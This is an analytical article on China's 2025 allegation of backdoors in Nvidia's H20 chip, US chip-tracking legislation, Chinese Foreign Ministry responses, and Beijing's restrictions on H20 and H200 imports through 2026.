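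The regulator published no evidence for its claim about the H20 itself. It did not identify a component, a test, a suspicious signal or a flaw that other researchers could check. Yet in its notice it asked Nvidia to explain the risks from backdoors in the H20 as though someone had already shown that they existed. Still, a regulator may reasonably ask questions before having proof, and a supplier knows more about its own chip than its customers do.

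Chinese engineers could also have examined the chip themselves, with perhaps a million H20s in the country. No one seems to have published evidence that they found a backdoor. This is only weak evidence against the allegation, because a well-hidden backdoor is hard to find and a government that found one might keep the details secret.

### Nvidia's denials

On the day of the summons, an Nvidia spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company's chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". This denial covers remote access and control but does not clearly cover a function that only reports a chip's location.

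MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported on August 6 that the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., had published a fuller statement a few days after the first. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber wrote that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. He also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Reber argued that any deliberate opening in a chip would likewise help hackers.

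Reber did not mention China or the H20 in the statement, and he addressed much of it to American "pundits and policymakers" who wanted kill switches. He was trying both to reassure customers in China and to resist new rules in Washington. He distinguished controls built into hardware from optional software that customers run with their knowledge and consent, and Nvidia later relied on that distinction when it offered its own location software.

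Nvidia's denials are weak evidence that no backdoor existed. Admitting to one would have lost the company billions of dollars in sales, so it had a strong reason to deny the allegation. It also had a strong reason not to build a backdoor, because discovery would damage its business everywhere. Nvidia did not publish test results that would let outsiders confirm its answer.

Outside specialists mostly discussed the American proposals and did not report inspecting an H20. Software experts told Reuters that a chip's location could be verified without weakening its security, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory checks could endanger the systems that use the chips. Both views can be right, because a careful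 design may be safe but a legal deadline makes a careless one more likely. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that poorly designed rules could erode foreign customers' trust in American chips. The summons was an early sign of this effect, since a bill that Congress had not passed was already giving China a reason to question the H20.

Later in August, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. OODA Loop's *Nvidia* quotes the company's reply: "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." The reported devices were in shipments under investigation, not in the chips' circuits, so they are not evidence of a backdoor in the H20. But a Chinese buyer might still find Nvidia's assurance insufficient, because someone else could tamper with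 the equipment after it left the company.

### Nvidia's tracking software and the bill in 2026

In May 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had publicly said it could not track its products after selling them. That December the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country a chip is in. Customers choose whether to install it, and The Decoder reported that Nvidia was expected to offer the location feature first on its Blackwell chips, which are newer than the Hopper generation that includes the H20. The software is strong evidence that Nvidia could build tracking, but it does not show whether chips the company had sold months earlier contained hidden functions.

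Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia supports the same conclusion. MIT Technology Review published it on November 12, 2026, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises the article. According to Foster, when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this", though they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

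This account comes from a sponsor of the bill, recalling unrecorded conversations. It is still plausible, because Nvidia had made a similar concession before. AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that the company had acknowledged that a system for sending limited data about a chip's location was technically feasible to develop. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, has cited that acknowledgment to counter the industry's objections. But acknowledging that Nvidia could develop such a system is not an admission that it has already installed one.

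By the end of November 2026, Nvidia was no longer relying only on optional software. Days before Jensen Huang's hearing in Congress, it announced that it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

Meanwhile, lawmakers were loosening the Chip Security Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated two weeks before the summons, extended the deadline for location checks from 180 days to a year. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would require a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The Commerce Department would choose among several options. The strictest would make a chip signal its location when it came online, but periodic inspections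 of a data centre could also qualify, so an exported chip might need no tracking function.

Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would propose a separate bill requiring licences to operate advanced chips, with the licence checked before a chip could connect. Such a rule would come much closer to the remote shutdown that the Cyberspace Administration described in 2025 than anything in the Chip Security Act.

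The Chip Security Act was close to a vote in early December 2026. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed and that three bills would be added. The Chip Security Act was probably among them, since it had been one of three under consideration in November, but congressional leaders had not released the text by December 4.

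The Cyberspace Administration does not appear to have published any result in the sixteen months after the summons, either a finding that the H20 contained a backdoor or a statement clearing it. The Foreign Ministry did not repeat the allegation in its published answers. By August 12, 2025, officials had already sent notices discouraging Chinese companies from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

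## What the Foreign Ministry said when China discouraged buying Nvidia chips

In late July 2025, the Chinese government began discouraging Chinese customers from buying Nvidia chips. The Foreign Ministry had a standard answer to questions about American restrictions, but its spokespeople said much less when reporters asked about Chinese ones.

### The summons and the H20 notices

On July 31, the day of the summons, the news agency AFP asked the ministry for details and a comment. Guo Jiakun replied, "I'd refer you to competent authorities for anything specific," according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 31, 2025* (2025). That was his whole answer, and it included no criticism of American controls. The referral was reasonable because the Cyberspace Administration had published its own notice and knew what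 it had asked Nvidia.

Elsewhere in the session, Guo invited foreign companies to become more involved in China's economy. He also asked the United States, which was ending a tariff exemption for small parcels, to provide a "fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for companies from all countries.

The H20 notices were harder to address because the government had not announced them. On August 12, Bloomberg Government reported that Chinese authorities had sent them to a range of firms over the previous few weeks. The notices most strongly discouraged state enterprises and private companies from using H20s for government or national security work. The report cited unnamed people familiar with the matter and described discouragement, not a ban.

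Reuters asked about the guidance the next day. Lin Jian answered, "I am not familiar with what you mentioned" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Remarks on August 13, 2025*, 2025). This is hard to take literally, because the question also mentioned that Chinese regulators had raised concerns with Nvidia about vulnerabilities, which the Cyberspace Administration had announced publicly two weeks earlier. If officials prepared the remarks in writing, as seems likely, they also had time to look the matter up. Lin referred a question about a Chinese project in Nauru to the competent authorities in the same document. He did not do so for the H20 question, perhaps because a referral would have implied that some authority had notices to explain.

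Lin had said more the day before, when Reuters asked whether Trump might let Nvidia sell China a version of its newer Blackwell chip. According to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Remarks on August 12, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), he referred questions about the specifics elsewhere but said he hoped the United States would keep supply chains "stable and unimpeded".

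### The September order on the RTX Pro 6000D

On September 17 the Financial Times, citing three unnamed people, reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. The RTX Pro 6000D is a different product from the H20. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) describes it as a workstation chip that buyers can repurpose for AI and that Nvidia designed to avoid triggering US restrictions. Several companies had indicated they would buy tens of thousands. Bloomberg's own unnamed sources partly corroborate the story, although both outlets may have spoken to the same people.

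The reporting does not support a claim that Beijing formally banned all of Nvidia's AI chips, though some accounts still describe the order that way. The mistake began with the first version of the Financial Times story. Reuters' *China tells tech firms to stop buying all of Nvidia’s AI chips* repeated it in the headline, although the only model the report named was the RTX Pro 6000D. The Financial Times then removed the word "all", and Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) carried a correction the same day. The practical difference may have been small, because the August notices already discouraged the H20 and American rules barred Nvidia's stronger chips.

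Two days before the story appeared, China's market regulator accused Nvidia of breaking the country's anti-monopoly law. The ministry's published record for that day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2025* (2025), contains no question about the accusation. Reporters asked about TikTok and the US-China trade talks then under way in Madrid. When a Chinese outlet asked about Cybersecurity Week, Lin spoke about shared threats without mentioning Nvidia. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on September 16, 2025* (2025) doesn't mention the antitrust case either.

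On September 18, after Jensen Huang said he was disappointed by the report about the RTX Pro 6000D, AFP asked Lin to comment and to confirm the order. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on September 18, 2025* (2025), Lin referred AFP to the competent authorities for specifics, then said, "We oppose taking discriminatory measures against certain countries on trade and tech issues." He added that China was willing to maintain dialogue and cooperation to keep supply chains stable.

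Lin did not say whose discrimination he meant. He was probably thinking of American controls, which spokespeople usually call discriminatory. But the question was about a Chinese order against an American product, so as a direct answer, his sentence would condemn his own government. Reuters' *China says it is willing to maintain dialogue* (2025) quoted a slightly different translation and left out the referral, which made the reply look more like a direct comment on the order than it was. China.Table's *Ahead of Trump-Xi phone call* (2025) noted that the two presidents were about to speak, which also gave the ministry a reason to be vague.

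### Few H20s, then a trickle of H200s

Nvidia had thought it might ship at least $2 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to October 26, 2025, but the chip brought in about $50 million, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. That was less than a thousandth of the $57.0 billion in total revenue that Nvidia (2025) reported. Colette Kress said large orders had never materialised, and blamed geopolitical tensions and growing competition. Some customers already had American licences, so the US government was no longer the only obstacle.

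Much the same happened with the H200, which Trump agreed in December to release. On January 13, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would deny licences for such chips and began reviewing applications case by case, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). That same week, Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter the country. One person briefed on the instruction called it "basically a ban for now", according to Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia’s H200 imports, sources say* (2026). The officials gave no reason and did not say whether the block was temporary, Zakomoldina wrote, citing three Reuters sources.

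The ministry's transcripts for the next two days contain no question about the customs block. On January 14, the state news agency Xinhua asked about innovation, and spokesperson Mao Ning said that China would "oppose technological barriers" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2026*, 2026). The next day, AFP asked about Trump's 25% share of H200 sales, and Mao replied that China had made its position clear more than once (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on January 15, 2026*, 2026).

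Before the end of the month, Beijing partly relented and approved imports of several hundred thousand H200s while Huang was visiting China, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *China Approves Import of First Batch of Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026). Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) reported that the first approvals went to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. When AFP asked the Foreign Ministry to confirm the news, Guo said the ministry had responded "on multiple occasions" and referred the specifics to the competent authorities, as recorded in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 29, 2026* (2026). The ministry had not said in its earlier responses whether China would let the chip in.

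Few chips followed. In late February an American enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). DIGITIMES Asia's *US clears Nvidia’s H200 for China, but Beijing can still say no* reported that by May the United States had cleared around ten Chinese buyers, but none had received a delivery. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the American export controls, called exports so far "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). In August China approved deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent one licence at a time. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside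 the mainland.

Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to October 25, 2026. Its forecast of $108 billion in total sales for that quarter had included no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. On November 17, however, Kress, then interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" these products to China but did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) carried Reuters' report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each.

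When AFP asked about the halt the next day, Guo said China had repeatedly explained its principled position on American chip exports to China, according to Yicai's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026). By then the United States had issued licences, and the known obstacle was on the Chinese side.

### Why Beijing turned against the chips

Security is the only reason the Cyberspace Administration has publicly given for its concern about the H20. That fits the August notices, which emphasised government work, and a reported ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres, which Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, dates to November 2025. It is a poor explanation for China's other decisions on Nvidia chips. If officials had believed that Washington could switch off the chips at will, they would have been reckless to approve several hundred thousand of them for the country's largest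 internet companies. The database also lists a reported restriction on a gaming chip, the RTX 5090D V2, in May 2026. A published technical finding or rules that applied only to sensitive users would make the security explanation much stronger.

Most press accounts of the September order instead favour the explanation that Beijing wants to build up its own chipmakers. Free Malaysia Today's *China tells tech firms to stop buying Nvidia’s AI chips* (2025) described the order as part of a broader push to reduce reliance on American technology, and Gordon's *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (2025) also saw it as support for domestic chips. An unnamed executive at one of the affected companies told the Financial Times that "the message is now loud and clear", according to Techzine's *China bans big tech companies from buying Nvidia chips*. Officials had reportedly concluded that chips from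 the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon now matched the models Nvidia made for China (McKay, *China just Banned its Tech Giants from Buying NVIDIA Chips*).

If that is the motive, China should refuse chips that its own companies can match and ration those they cannot. According to a Reuters report reposted by LexisNexis, Huawei's products rival the H20 but lag far behind the H200, which is about six times as powerful. The outcome roughly fits, since H20 sales almost vanished while some H200s got through. Beijing had also discussed making companies buy a quota of domestic chips before they could import foreign ones. But this explanation is weakened by being compatible with both a refusal and an approval. It would be more convincing if import limits loosened when Huawei fell short of demand and tightened when its output rose.

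Huang suggested that bargaining was behind the September order, saying in London that China and the United States had "larger agendas to work out" (ICTbusiness, *China Ordered Domestic Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chips*). The analyst Reva Goujon similarly argued that Beijing blocked the H200 because it thought Washington was eager to sell and could be pressed for wider concessions (GeokHub, *China Blocks Nvidia H200 AI Chips at Customs Despite U.S. Export Approval*). Semafor read the January approvals as a sign of warmer relations before a planned visit by Trump. But Trump visited Beijing in May, and six months later most of the chips were still waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing may have failed to get what it wanted, but it did not publicly demand a particular concession in exchange for letting the H200 in. Records of the talks could show whether officials did so in private.

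The last explanation is wounded pride. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States would not sell China its best chips, or even its second or third best, and that it wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. The Financial Times reported the following month that senior Chinese leaders found this insulting. The timing fits, since the summons came about two weeks after the interview. Heise's *USA allow export, but China does not let second-rate AI chips in* framed the H200 block in the same way, since Blackwell chips remained off limits. But offence alone is unlikely to have sustained the policy for sixteen months, particularly after Washington offered a far better chip. Lutnick's remarks more likely helped officials who already favoured Chinese chips, because he openly described the dependence they feared.

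Support for domestic chipmakers is therefore the main explanation for Beijing's limits, and security probably mattered for government users. Negotiations may have affected when Beijing tightened or relaxed them, but they do not explain why the limits lasted.

### Whether the ministry contradicts itself

The ministry's statements are easy to criticize as inconsistent, because it asked Washington to keep supply chains open while other parts of the Chinese government were telling companies to cancel orders. On the day the Financial Times reported the September order, Lin said that China would "reject all forms of protectionism", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on September 17, 2025* (2025). Mao promised to oppose technological barriers in the same week that customs officials were turning away the H200.

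In China's defence, it can turn down the H20 because it distrusts the chip and still object to the United States denying it Blackwell chips or telling companies in other countries what they may sell to China. Its refusal also leaves Nvidia free to sell the H20 elsewhere.

This defence works for the ministry's narrower complaint that Washington restricts China's access to chips for political reasons. But if Beijing's main aim was to win customers for Huawei, discouraging Nvidia purchases would still break the promise to reject all protectionism. Even a genuine security measure would be easier to defend if companies could read the rule and challenge it.

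In these answers, the ministry itself did not argue that any country may check the security of the products it buys. Guo could have made that argument on July 31. To make it in August or September, Lin would have had to confirm notices and orders that his government had never published.
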